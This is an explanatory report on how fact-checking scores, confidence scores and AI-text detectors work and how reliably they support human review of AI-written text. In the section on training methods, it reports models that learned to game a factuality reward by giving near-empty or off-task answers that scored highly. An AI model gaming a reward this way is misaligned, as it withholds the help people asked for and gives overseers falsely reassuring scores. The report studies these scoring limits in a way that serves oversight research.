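# How reliable automated credibility scores are as aids to human oversight of AI outputs

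## What credibility scores measure and how an overseer uses them

An automated credibility score is a number or label that software attaches to a text to show how far a reader should believe it, or whether a machine wrote it. These scores have spread alongside large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The models write fluently but make factual mistakes, and they produce far more text than people can check line by line. An overseer, who may be an editor, teacher, content moderator or paid rater, still has to judge that text, approve it or act on it, and now often sees a score next to it.

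Credibility scores come in three kinds. A fact-checking score measures how well evidence supports a statement or a whole answer. A confidence score estimates how likely a system's own answer or verdict is to be correct. An AI-text detector's score estimates whether a language model wrote a text. All three can appear as percentages, so a hurried reader can easily confuse them.

An editor at a health charity might have to decide whether to print a chatbot's paragraph in a leaflet on bumped heads in small children. The chatbot drafted the eleven-sentence paragraph from a few medical web pages. One tool gives the paragraph a support score of 82%, and another labels it "AI".

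The 82% is a fact-checking score. Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* is the manual for a commercial tool that produces such scores. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means that a model answers from documents it has looked up.) The manual defines the support score as a number from 0 to 1, roughly the fraction of claims in the text that the supplied documents fully back, with each sentence counting as one claim. So the editor's 82% probably means that the documents fully backed nine of the eleven sentences. It does not mean that the paragraph has an 82% chance of being right. A sentence fails even if only part of it lacks backing. For example, the sentence "Larry Page and Sergey Brin founded Google in 1975" fails because the year is wrong, even though the people are right. The manual also describes the score as indicating overall accuracy, which is a stronger claim than its definition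 supports.

The two failed sentences could be anything from a harmless aside to dangerous advice. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of the AI Overviews that Google places above its search results. One Overview, answering a parent whose child had bumped their head, included an instruction to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages contained.

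The editor already knew that the label "AI" applied. If the detector had given a percentage, its meaning would have depended on the product. GPTZero explains, in guidance updated in October 2026, that its figure is the program's confidence in one label for the entire document, so "100% AI" does not mean that a machine wrote every sentence. Turnitin's percentage is the share of the prose that the program judges likely to be machine-written, according to its guide for teachers, *Using the AI Writing Report*.

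### Truth, support and authorship

The editor needs to know whether the eleven sentences are true, and neither tool measured that. A source can be wrong or out of date, and a sentence that repeats it faithfully will still pass a support check. *DREAM* (Ben Avraham, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 15 pairs of claims. Each pair had a correct claim and a plausible false one, each with a source that backed it. As more of the correct claims were replaced with false ones, the citation-checking score of an existing benchmark, DeepResearch Bench, stayed flat, while a score based on independent evidence fell roughly in step with the real error rate. The experiment shows that every claim in a text can have a supporting source and still be false, but it doesn't show how often this happens in practice, because giving every false claim a matching source guaranteed the flat score.

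True statements without support are common. *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) reports a test in which Oumi, a company that builds checking software, put 1,609 factual questions to Google. About 91% of the AI Overviews gave the right answer. That includes 39% in which the cited sources backed every claim and 52% in which at least one claim lacked backing. Oumi checked only the answer to the question asked, so some of the unsupported claims may well be false.

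Citation support can still indicate that a claim is true, but how well it does so depends on what is scored. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), claims in ChatGPT's answers scored 3.47 for factuality when the attached citation supported them, while claims that no retrieved page supported scored lowest, at 2.84. In their set of 3,611 health questions, Agnoli and colleagues found no relation between the share of supported statements in an overview and its score against physicians' lists of what a good answer should contain (a rank correlation of 0.01, where 0 is no relation and 1 a perfect one).

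These results conflict less than they seem to, because the ChatGPT figures compare single claims while the health audit compares whole answers. Omissions accounted for 89% of the accuracy points those answers lost, and checking the sentences in an answer can't detect what it left out. The audit's support classifier also disagreed with human coders on about one statement in five, which is enough to obscure a weak relationship. A support score therefore deserves some trust for a single sentence, but much less for the whole answer.

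Whether a human or an AI wrote a text is even less closely related to whether it is true. *CrisisFake* (2026), a study of AI-text detection in disaster posts, gives three examples: people write false rumours, a chatbot can repeat an official warning accurately, and someone caught in a disaster may have a chatbot translate their plea for help. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, ran an experiment with every combination of true or false story and human or AI headline. They took eight true stories from mainstream outlets and eight false ones from fact-checking sites, and used both the original human headline and a ChatGPT rewrite for each.

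Readers treat a label about who wrote a text as evidence of whether it is true, though these are separate questions. In Altay and Gilardi's two experiments, with 4,976 people, the label "AI-generated" lowered belief in both true and false headlines, whether humans or AI had written them. The drop was small, 2.66 percentage points compared with 9.33 for a label reading "False", so people did not treat the two labels as equivalent. They assumed that AI had picked the topic and written the whole piece, and the effect disappeared when the researchers explained that it had only polished the text or written a first draft. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports a similar tendency in a probability sample of UK adults.

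The confusion did more damage with pictures. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) asked 1,354 people to judge news posts, some with labels on AI-made images. The labels raised correct judgements of false claims with AI images from 82.1% to 84.9%. But they also made people doubt true claims that came with labelled images, and believe false claims more often when the image was human-made.

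Software can also treat a text's origin as a sign of whether it is true. In *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models* (2023), programs trained to spot false news did much worse on true stories that ChatGPT had paraphrased than on true stories in human wording. Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* that a high benchmark result shows only that an AI-text detector can separate two sets of texts in one dataset. Those sets may differ in topic, length or genre as well as authorship, so the result doesn't prove that the detector measures authorship.

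### Where overseers meet these scores

AI companies collect ratings of model answers to train and evaluate their systems. The ratings are meant to reflect whether the answers are true, but there are a great many answers to rate. Agnoli and colleagues faced this problem on a small scale. They had 41,180 physician-written criteria to mark, and their coders had no clinical training, so they used a language model, GPT-4.1, after checking on a sample that it agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agree with one another.

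A business whose chatbot serves customers wants to catch bad sentences before anyone reads them. Google Cloud designed its checker to respond within half a second so that it can run on every reply. Support is often the right thing to measure in this setting, because the firm's own documents are the authority. For example, a chatbot's statement about refunds is true if it matches the firm's refund policy. In the editor's case, a statement about a child with a head injury could match the medical web pages and still be false.

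Social media moderators care whether a post is true or harmful, but they may be tempted to use an AI-text detector as a shortcut. *CrisisFake* warns that rejecting posts because a detector flags them may suppress honest reports from people who had machine help with their grammar or their English. Authorship does matter when screening student essays or peer reviews of scientific papers, because the rule concerns who did the work, and an essay without errors can still break it.

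### Right flags and wrong flags

Most of these jobs use a score to flag something for review, such as a sentence or an essay. As an invented example, suppose a fact-checking tool goes through 100 AI-written sentences, 20 of which are false.

| | False sentences | True sentences | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 72 | 76 |
| All | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The tool flagged eight of the 80 sound sentences. These are false positives, and their share of all the sound sentences, 10%, is the false positive rate. The tool also missed four of the 20 false sentences. These are false negatives, and the false negative rate is 20%. With an AI-text detector, the columns become "machine-written" and "human-written", and a false positive is human writing that the detector labels machine-written.

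The base rate is the share of all checked items that are false or machine-written, here 20%. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged items that the tool flagged correctly, here 16 of 24, or 67%. An overseer looking at a flag wants the positive predictive value, which is easy to confuse with the false positive rate. In the table, one flag in three is wrong, though a reader could take the 10% false positive rate to mean that only one in ten is. If the batch had fewer false sentences, a larger share of the flags would be wrong.

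Someone also has to choose the threshold, the score above which the tool flags an item or accepts a verdict. (On a support score, low numbers are the bad sign instead.) With a stricter threshold, the same tool might flag only 12 sentences, ten of them false. The positive predictive value rises to 83% and the false positive rate falls to 2.5%, but the tool now misses half of the false sentences. Turnitin made this kind of choice when it stopped showing AI percentages from 1 to 19 because it had found more false positives in that range.

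Because error rates change with the threshold, researchers also measure discrimination, the ability of a score to rank bad items above good ones. They usually use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that the score marks a randomly chosen false sentence as more suspect than a randomly chosen true one, with ties counting half. Random ranking gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The flags alone in the table give 0.85, the average of the 80% of false sentences that the tool caught and the 90% of true sentences that it left unflagged.

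A tool is calibrated if its stated confidence matches the actual frequency, so that items it scores 80% are right 80% of the time. It can be calibrated without discriminating at all between true and false sentences. If it gave every sentence in the table an 80% chance of being true, it would be perfectly calibrated on that batch but wouldn't help find the 20 false ones. GPTZero makes a calibration claim when it puts the error rate of its "highly confident" results below 2%. The editor's 82% is a share of sentences, not a probability, so it implies no such error rate.

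### Following the score too far, or not far enough

An overseer combines the tool's judgement with their own, and this can go wrong in two ways. Over-reliance means following the tool when it is wrong, and so judging worse than without it. Under-reliance means not following the tool when it is right. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) measures both in people checking the accuracy of AI-written sentences. For under-reliance, it counts the mistakes people made when the tool had the right verdict. For over-reliance, it takes the items the tool got wrong and compares people who saw the tool's output with people who did not see it, because some people would have got those items wrong anyway.

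In the table, the tool judged 88 sentences correctly and 12 wrongly. Suppose the editor, working alone, would get 75 right: 66 of the 88 and 9 of the 12. With the tool's flags, the editor gets 80 of the 88 right but only 5 of the 12. Over-reliance accounts for the drop from 9 to 5, and under-reliance for the eight sentences the editor still gets wrong although the tool judged them correctly. The editor's total with the flags is 85, which is better than 75 alone but below the tool's own 88.

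Any credibility score should be tested on whether a person using it judges better than a person without it, and better than the score alone. The editor passes the first test and fails the second. If the editor had kept the original nine, the total would have been 89, enough to pass both. Counting correct judgements is a simplification. A false sentence that gets into a leaflet on head injuries does far more harm than spending ten minutes rechecking a sound one, and a serious trial would weight the errors accordingly.

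Researchers call the result human augmentation when people with AI do better than people alone, and human-AI synergy when they do better than both people alone and AI alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a review of 106 experiments, found augmentation but no synergy on average. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), the same team's self-updating successor, finds the same pattern as in the editor's case, using a much larger body of evidence. Across 1,955 comparisons, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 comparisons that also tested AI alone, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone.

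Those averages cover many kinds of task besides checking text, and results varied so much between experiments that the averages are of little use for predicting how a particular tool will perform. On a task similar to the editor's, Jain and colleagues did get better results than either the human raters or the AI alone, by accepting the AI's verdict where its confidence was high and sending the remaining sentences to people.

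## How a fact-checking score is produced

The tool behind the editor's 82% counted each sentence as one claim and compared it with a few supplied pages. Most fact-checking scores in research come from a longer procedure. A program splits the answer into claims, drops those that can't be checked, searches for evidence on the rest, judges each claim and combines the verdicts into a number. Language models, which can make mistakes themselves, usually do both the splitting and the judging.

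Suppose someone asks a chatbot who Mary I of England was and gets this invented reply:

> Mary I, the daughter of Henry VIII and Catherine of Aragon, became Queen of England in July 1553. Her life reads like a tragedy, and she died in London in 1559.

The facts are right except for the last one, because Mary died in 1558.

### From answer to verdicts

VeriScore is a widely used program of this kind, which Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, designed for long answers on any subject. It looks for "verifiable claims". Each describes a single event or state, together with the details of time and place that identify it. By that rule the reply about Mary contains three claims:

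1. Mary I was the daughter of Henry VIII and Catherine of Aragon.
2. Mary I became Queen of England in July 1553.
3. Mary I died in London in 1559.

The remark about tragedy is an opinion, so the program should drop it. If the program kept it, no source could confirm or refute it, and the score would fall even though the reply contained no more errors. The number of claims left after this step depends on the kind of text. Song and colleagues found 1.9 verifiable claims per sentence in GPT-4's answers to history questions and only 0.03 in its fiction.

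The third claim uses Mary's name where the reply has "she", because each claim has to make sense alone when the program uses it as a search query. VeriScore's splitter therefore reads up to three sentences before the one it is splitting and one after.

The program then sends each claim to Google and collects the title, link and snippet of up to ten results. A language model compares the claim with those snippets. It should accept a claim only if the evidence supports every part of it, so the third claim fails on the year even though London is right.

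A claim that fails the check isn't necessarily false. When human annotators checked 320 claims against their search results, they marked 55% as supported, under 3% as contradicted and 42% as inconclusive. Contradictions were so rare that Song and colleagues merged them with the inconclusive cases into one category, "unsupported". For example, the claim that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era was unsupported because no search snippet mentioned both the era and the stuffed tigers. An overseer should therefore usually read an "unsupported" flag as meaning that the search was inconclusive.

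### Turning verdicts into a number

The simplest score is factual precision:

precision = supported claims ÷ all claims checked

For the reply about Mary, that is 2 ÷ 3, or 67%. Precision favours saying very little. A chatbot that answered only "Mary I was Queen of England" would get 100%. VeriScore therefore also calculates recall, which depends on K, the number of claims expected in an answer of that type:

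recall = min(supported claims ÷ K, 1)

The final score is the harmonic mean of the two, an average that stays close to the lower value:

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If no claim has support, the score is zero. With K set at 4, the reply's recall is 2 ÷ 4, or 50%, and its F1@4 is 57%.

The score depends heavily on K, which Song and colleagues set separately for each type of text, at the median number of claims in the answers of all the models they tested. K was 26 for biographies and 11 for a collection of ordinary ChatGPT conversations. With K at 26, the reply about Mary has a recall of 8% and a final score of 14%, mainly because it is two sentences long. *Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026), which also trains models with VeriScore's verdicts, calls the recall part "helpfulness". That name overstates what recall measures, since the formula counts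 true claims whether or not they help anyone.

The same effect appears in published results. *HalluLens* (2025) reports that GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0 on one set of long answers with K at 64, but 66.4 with K at 178. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision in that comparison, 92.8, but an F1@64 of only 73.5. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), Amatya, Setty and colleagues changed the pool of models that determined K, and the scores of identical answers moved by more than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. F1@K is reasonable for comparing models on the same prompts, but an editor with a single paragraph would learn more from the precision and the number of claims used to calculate it.

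### The same text split differently

Another program might split the reply about Mary into six shorter claims: she was Henry's daughter, she was Catherine's daughter, she became Queen of England, this happened in July 1553, she died in London, and she died in 1559. Then only one of the six claims fails. A program that splits answers more finely would also find more claims in a typical answer, so K should rise too. The table assumes K doubles.

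| Splitting | Supported | Precision | K | Recall | F1@K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three claims with their details | 2 of 3 | 67% | 4 | 50% | 57% |
| Six short claims | 5 of 6 | 83% | 8 | 63% | 71% |

Both rows use the same reply and evidence. If the finer splitter had also kept the remark about tragedy, precision would have been 5 ÷ 7, or 71%.

Splitting text into longer claims means that one wrong detail fails the whole claim, but splitting it into shorter ones can remove the context that made them true. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example of a sentence that puts France's population at 64.5 million as of 2026, excluding overseas departments. Shortening it to "France has a population of 64.5 million" removes the year and the territory covered. The paper's program keeps such details attached to the core fact during the search but scores them separately. For Mary's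 death, it could treat the place as the core fact and the year as an attached detail, and fail only the year.

Liu and colleagues also remove repeated claims. For example, their splitter may turn a sentence saying that Ronaldo played for Corinthians and won two trophies there into four claims, listing "played for Corinthians" twice, once with each trophy. If the repeat stayed in, the score would be calculated over four claims instead of three.

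The effect on real texts can be large. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) tested several splitting methods on the same collection of AI-written biographies. The average number of claims per biography that were faithful to its wording ranged from 20.0 to 42.3 depending on the method, and factual precision changed too. Finer splitting raised the score for Mary, but it doesn't always do so, and the method that produced the most faithful claims in this study gave lower precision than most of the others.

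The choice of splitting method seems to affect comparisons between texts less than it affects the absolute scores. Liu and colleagues tested three methods on 157 ChatGPT biographies that people had already scored. With each method, the automatic scores correlated with the human scores at between 0.86 and 0.91. The choice therefore matters most to someone who uses a fixed threshold, such as 80%, to decide whether a text passes.

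Outright mistakes in splitting an answer into claims look uncommon. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers checked 410 claims by hand and found 409 faithful to the original answer, though 13 needed surrounding text to make sense. *VetScore* (2026), which covers answers to veterinary questions, reports problems in 11 of 120 passages. Most were minor, and correcting them changed the scores by an average of 0.006 across all 120 passages.

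Even a rare splitting mistake can hide an important error in the reply. *DecMetrics* (2025) warns that a splitting model may change a false claim into a true one. If it replaced the reply's wrong year for Mary's death with the correct one, 1558, the reply would score 100%. Wanner and colleagues recommend comparing every claim with the original sentence and discarding those that the sentence doesn't support. That would remove the altered date, but the wrong year in the reply would then go unchecked.

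### From FActScore to verifiers that choose when to search

The procedure took its current form in *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023). Earlier researchers had often judged whole sentences, but about 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. Min and colleagues split AI-written biographies into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information, and checked them against Wikipedia. A model's FActScore is the share of facts that Wikipedia supports, averaged over its responses, excluding refusals, and ChatGPT's was 58%.

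People first did the checking by hand, for about $4 per biography. Min and colleagues then automated it. One language model split the text into facts, a retrieval program picked out Wikipedia passages, and another language model used them to label each fact true or false.

The formula from Min and colleagues assumes that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact, that every fact matters equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Biographies checked against Wikipedia fit these assumptions fairly well. The researchers say the method doesn't suit debatable subjects.

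SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator of 2024, used Google Search instead of Wikipedia and covered more than biographies. It added steps to rewrite vague claims and discard those irrelevant to the question, as well as the F1@K formula that VeriScore later adopted. The process was slow and expensive because a single claim could need 13 calls to a language model or search engine: two to prepare the claim, five to write queries, five to run them and one to reach a verdict.

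VeriScore mainly changed how text is split into claims. SAFE had produced claims such as "3.2 is a number", and it had split one sentence about a Napoleonic museum into four overlapping claims, the first being that the museum is a place. Song and colleagues restricted the splitter to verifiable claims and gave it the surrounding sentences, so the claims no longer needed a separate rewriting step. Three raters compared the two programs' lists for checkable content and preferred VeriScore's 93% of the time. VeriScore also dropped the relevance check, which had been discarding good claims. *VeriFastScore* (2025) then reduced the computation needed by running a batch of searches for the text's sentences and having one specially trained model split the text and judge the claims in a single step.

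These programs run fixed steps, whether or not a claim needs them. A newer design lets the model make more of the decisions. FIRE, from 2025, keeps searching until it can decide on a claim, but it checks each claim separately. In *EAVer*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to manage the checking of a whole answer. The training used 1,447 worked demonstrations from Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model.

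EAVer first lists the claims, groups those about the same person or event, and marks its confidence in each one as high, medium or low. If its confidence is high for every claim in a group, it gives its verdicts without searching. Otherwise it runs a focused search for the group, writes a short memo on what it found and uses that memo for related claims. The three claims about Mary would probably form one group and need one search or none. On average, the best version of EAVer made 3.14 searches per answer, compared with 15.62 for VeriFastScore and 107 for SAFE.

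The danger is that the checker may confidently make the same mistake as the chatbot. If EAVer also dated Mary's death to 1559, it might never look the date up. The available evidence suggests that this does less harm than one might expect. When Zheng and colleagues switched off the confidence rule on a benchmark with human labels, searches rose from 4.10 to 7.65 per answer, but the verdicts got slightly worse overall.

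Searching can itself introduce errors. For the claim that Einstein won the Nobel Prize in 1922, a search finds pages that mention both the 1921 prize and its presentation in 1922, which a model can easily misread. Still, an average can hide the cases where skipping a search does serious harm. An overseer would also want to know whether each verdict came from evidence or the model's memory.

### Supplied documents and direct verdicts

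Grounded checking, the kind that produced the editor's 82%, tests a claim only against a supplied document, while open-web checking looks for support in any source the search can reach.

Grounded checking needs no search and can run on a small model. *MiniCheck* (2024) describes one with 770 million parameters, far fewer than a typical chatbot has. It takes a sentence and a document and produces a number between 0 and 1, where anything above 0.5 counts as support. When there are several documents, only one has to support the sentence, so a second document that contradicts it does not change the verdict. VeriScore's rules, by contrast, treat such a conflict as inconclusive.

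A sentence can contain several facts, and the evidence for one fact can be spread across the document. In one example, a summary says that airlines blame both weather and labour problems, "but experts disagree". The expert in the source accepted the weather excuse and rejected only the labour one, so the summary is partly wrong.

To teach the model to catch such errors, the researchers had GPT-4 write pairs of sentences that supported a fact only when read together. They turned the pairs into documents, then made versions that left out one sentence of a pair. On a benchmark of about 13,000 items, the trained model came close to GPT-4's accuracy and cost $0.24 to run, compared with $107 for GPT-4.

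It did so without splitting the sentences first. Splitting hardly changed GPT-4's accuracy on the same benchmark and roughly doubled the cost. But *CREDENCE* (2026) reports that its splitting method improved fact-checking accuracy on all five benchmarks, by 0.2 percentage points on simple claims and by 25.8 on complex scientific ones. The complexity of the claims probably explains part of the disagreement. The two papers also combined verdicts differently. In the MiniCheck experiment, a sentence passed only if all its parts did, while *CREDENCE* took the majority verdict, so a claim with one false part out of three could still pass.

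An overseer may want a sentence split into separate claims even where splitting doesn't improve accuracy. *MiniCheck* gives a verdict on the whole sentence and doesn't show which part failed. Someone correcting the reply about Mary would want to know that the year is wrong.

The quickest method is to show a language model the whole answer and ask whether it is correct. This takes a single call, and the same model can also comment on clarity or tone. But *Can We Trust the Judges?* (Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, 2026) points out that the verdict can change with the wording of the request, and that the judging model may miss the same errors as the model that wrote the answer. In the paper's tests on increasingly wrong versions of reference answers, split-and-compare methods tracked the decline in accuracy better than direct verdicts did.

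Without a search, the result depends heavily on what the judging model knows. In the experiments by Zheng and colleagues, a small model working from memory accepted about 90% of unsupported claims. Claude Opus 4.8 still accepted 42% of such claims on the benchmark with human labels, but its overall result there was better than that of every older program that used search. Only EAVer did better. A strong model's direct verdict can therefore compete with the older pipelines, but it gives the overseer no source to check.

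### What the scores miss

Like the support check in the health audit, all these methods tend to miss omissions. Min and colleagues give the example of a short biography of Mary I whose individual facts are correct. It says she was excluded from the line of succession but never explains how she got back into it and became queen. Recall doesn't solve this, because K sets how many true claims an answer should have without specifying which ones, so true claims about Mary's relatives would count toward K as much as the missing explanation.

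Amatya and colleagues found that VeriScore gives credit for true claims that are irrelevant to the question. When they removed these claims from long answers, precision fell by 4 to 7 percentage points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on more general requests.

A score can reflect omissions if the answer is compared with a full reference answer. The factual correctness measure in RAGAS, a toolkit for testing systems that answer from documents, splits both the chatbot's answer and the reference into claims and checks each set against the other. But someone has to write the reference first, and an editor who already had one would have little need for the chatbot's paragraph. A model giving a direct verdict could also detect omissions if the prompt mentions them and the model has enough information about the subject.

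Misleading emphasis is harder still to catch. Precision gives the same weight to a birthplace as to a drug dose and ignores the order of facts in an answer. Min and colleagues caution that their score may not suit text that deceives by implication. Splitting an answer into separate claims can also remove the connection between two facts. Song and colleagues discuss the claim that Chuck Norris's wins at a 1968 karate championship "solidified" his reputation as a martial artist. A checker could confirm both the wins and the reputation without showing that one led to the other. Grounded checkers that read whole sentences keep such connections within a sentence but not between sentences.

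Bad sources affect each method differently. A grounded checker treats the supplied document as correct by design. An open-web checker depends on whatever the search engine ranks highly, and VeriScore uses only snippets of those results. Even a reputable source can be wrong. Min and colleagues found a Wikipedia article whose text credited a film director with several awards for a debut, while a Wikipedia table listed one. A model judging from memory has no visible source, so an overseer can't trace a mistaken verdict to its origin.

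A fact-checker that relies on a fixed document collection, or on a model whose training ended last year, can't confirm that someone was appointed to a post last week, because its evidence is older than the claim. Live search helps only once someone has published the fact and the search engine has indexed it. Until then, the checker labels both true and invented claims "unsupported".

The choice of evidence also changes scores for much older facts. When Amatya and colleagues rechecked claims from AI-written biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, precision on the longer answers dropped by about 20 percentage points. The Wikipedia passages supported only two fifths of the claims that the web results had supported. An overseer therefore needs to know which evidence the program used in order to interpret a fact-checking score.

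## Testing whether fact-checking scores are right

The editor's 82% depends on eleven verdicts, and the tool could have got any of them wrong. To find out how often that happens, the charity could ask a doctor to label a few hundred sentences from past leaflets and count how often the tool's verdicts match the doctor's. It could also plant errors and see whether the tool catches them, try the tool on another subject, or give it the right web page and see whether its verdicts improve. Researchers have run all four tests, and the results depend heavily on the material.

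### Comparing verdicts with human labels

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the labels. It can make a bad tool look good when one label is much more common than the others. If 60% of the claims in a test set are false, 20% are true and the rest are impossible to settle, a program that labels every claim false has 60% accuracy.

Researchers therefore often report macro-F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each label, which counts a rare label as much as a common one. Each F1 score combines precision and recall. For the label "false", precision is the share of the program's "false" verdicts that are right, and recall is the share of false claims that it labels "false". The program that always answers "false" would get 0.75 for that label and zero for the other two, so its macro-F1 would be 0.25.

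Amatya and colleagues compared VeriScore's verdicts with human ones. Two of the researchers separately labelled 300 claims from AI-written answers, using web search results and without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. Where the two agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. The search results supported the other 35% of the rejected claims. *NewsBench* (2026) found a similar imbalance in claims from AI news reporting, where an AI judge was much more reliable when it confirmed a claim than when it rejected one.

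The 97% doesn't hold for harder material. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) ran VeriScore on sentences from deep research reports, which AI agents compile from many sources. VeriScore accepted only 37% of the sentences that the benchmark counted as supported, and 28% of all the sentences it accepted were unsupported. An overseer who deleted every sentence such a tool flagged would lose a lot of sound text.

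### When the verdicts are right but the score misleads

Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce five published methods for training models to be more factual. On a shared benchmark, none of the methods substantially improved on the untrained model. Changing the evidence, K or the judging model affected the scores more than the training did.

One of the methods, FAITH, produced a model that answered most requests in a few words. Its biographies contained 0.4 supported claims on average, compared with 12 for the untrained model, yet they had the highest precision of all. On more general requests, the model's precision was 10%, because the researchers scored answers with no claims as zero. Excluding those answers raised it to 78%.

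Another method rewarded a model for the share of its claims that VeriScore marked as supported. When asked for a biography of Diego Suarez, a garden designer, the model replied that it had no information about him and then explained what garden designers do. That reply scored 0.93 out of 1 on the factuality part of the reward. The verdicts on the individual claims may all have been correct, even though the reply didn't provide the biography.

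Scores for the same text can also vary. When Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same responses, it extracted identical lists of claims less than half the time. When a language model graded short answers against a reference, switching to a different grading model changed up to a third of the grades on one set of questions. The charity could test for this without a doctor by scoring the same leaflet several times and checking how much the scores vary.

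### Planting known errors

Human labels are slow to collect and open to dispute. Researchers who insert the errors themselves know exactly where they are.

Gharsallah and colleagues took 100 questions that people had typed into Google, each with a correct answer a few sentences long. Their program paraphrased each answer, picked out its most important facts and had a language model alter them in four batches, which gave five versions ranging from fully correct to mostly wrong. In an example about American independence, the second version has the wrong day and month for the Declaration, and the third also has the wrong year. In the fourth, Independence Day is not an official holiday, and in the fifth, the colonies broke away from Spain.

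A good score should fall steadily from version to version as the errors increase. Pearson correlation measures how closely the scores follow a straight line, and Kendall's tau measures how well they put the versions in the right order. The ideal value for both is −1.

| Method | Model | Pearson | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict | Gemma 3 4B | −0.63 | −0.79 |
| Direct verdict | Llama 3.3 70B | −0.74 | −0.86 |
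| Direct verdict | Mistral Small 3.1 24B | −0.71 | −0.76 |
| Direct verdict | Phi-4 14B | −0.74 | −0.81 |
| Direct verdict | Prometheus 2 7B | −0.62 | −0.70 |
| Direct verdict | Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.63 | −0.72 |
| RAGAS pipeline | GPT-4o mini | −0.87 | −0.95 |
| Pipeline with separate classifier | Gemma 3 12B | −0.82 | −0.96 |
| Pipeline with separate classifier | Llama 3.3 70B | −0.83 | −0.94 |

The direct judges had the correct answer, as the pipelines did, but they gave one overall score instead of comparing claims. Every pipeline did better than every judge. Llama 3.3 70B was used in both roles, and it did better when it only split the text and a small classifier did the comparison. The RAGAS score fell from about 1 for the correct version to about 0.2 for the worst version, which still had about 20% of its facts right.

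These experiments date from 2025 and used open models with at most 70 billion parameters as judges. The results are good evidence for splitting when the model is small. They don't establish whether splitting helps frontier models such as Claude Opus 4.8, whose direct verdicts can compete with pipelines.

A strong correlation also doesn't mean the scores are at the right level. A tool that gave the five versions 50%, 45%, 40%, 35% and 30% would get a perfect −1 on both measures, but an overseer with a threshold of 80% would reject even the correct answer. The test also counts altered facts whether or not they matter. The example question was who the United States won its independence from, and the first four versions all correctly name Britain.

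### Moving a checker to a new subject

Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues compared nine systems on four datasets in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (August 2026). SciFact contains expert-written biomedical claims, with research abstracts as evidence. AVeriTeC contains real claims from fact-checking organisations, with evidence from the web. ClimateFEVER pairs climate claims with Wikipedia, and ClimateCheck pairs social media posts about climate with a collection of 394,269 scientific abstracts.

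The systems included SANCTUARY and AIC CTU, the two best entries in a 2025 fact-checking contest based on AVeriTeC. They also included a simple classifier that learned which words go with which label and used no evidence. The table gives their macro-F1 scores.

| Dataset | SANCTUARY | AIC CTU | Word classifier, no evidence | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
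| AVeriTeC | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| ClimateFEVER | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| ClimateCheck | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.33 |

SANCTUARY had the best result on SciFact by a wide margin, but on ClimateCheck it did slightly worse than random guessing. ClimateCheck's posts use slang and hashtags, while its abstracts are in formal scientific English, so a search has few shared words to match. AIC CTU had won the contest on the official measure, which also considers the evidence a system finds, but SANCTUARY had the higher macro-F1 on all four datasets, including the contest's own.

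The word classifier scored 0.59 on ClimateCheck without seeing any evidence, so it must have learned that certain wording tends to go with certain labels. Two somewhat larger language classifiers, also without evidence, reached about 0.61. All three had trained on ClimateCheck claims, which gave them an advantage over the contest systems. A high score on a dataset whose wording helps predict its labels doesn't prove that a checker uses its evidence, so anyone choosing a benchmark should first try a program that sees only the claims. The order of a dataset's items can also reveal the labels, as *SciTrue* (2026) reports happened in a contest on scientific claims.

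The contest systems were far from the best available in 2026. The rules required open models that could run on a single graphics processor with at most 23 GB of memory and check a claim within a minute. The other language models in the main comparison were two versions of Llama 3.1, also an older open model. The figures show how poorly a ranking of checkers on one subject can predict their ranking on another, but they are a poor guide to how well today's strongest checkers perform.

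Obscure subjects cause a different problem, because there is often too little evidence to check the claims. *LLMPEDIA* (2026) reports a check of 20,092 claims from encyclopedia articles that language models wrote from memory. As the subjects became more obscure, the share of claims rated true fell from 94% to 56%, while the share rated false stayed under 2%. Many of the claims were unverifiable, and some of those may well be false, so the figures don't establish the paper's conclusion that the model wasn't making more false statements.

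### Finding the faulty stage

When a checker gets a claim wrong, the search may have missed the evidence or the model may have misread it. Researchers can tell these errors apart by replacing the retrieved evidence with the passages that human annotators marked as correct. Usmanova and colleagues did this with the two Llama models and concluded that retrieval is the main source of error. Accuracy rose by 14 to 22 percentage points, with the largest gain on ClimateFEVER, where a claim typically needs two to five Wikipedia passages and a search may find only one.

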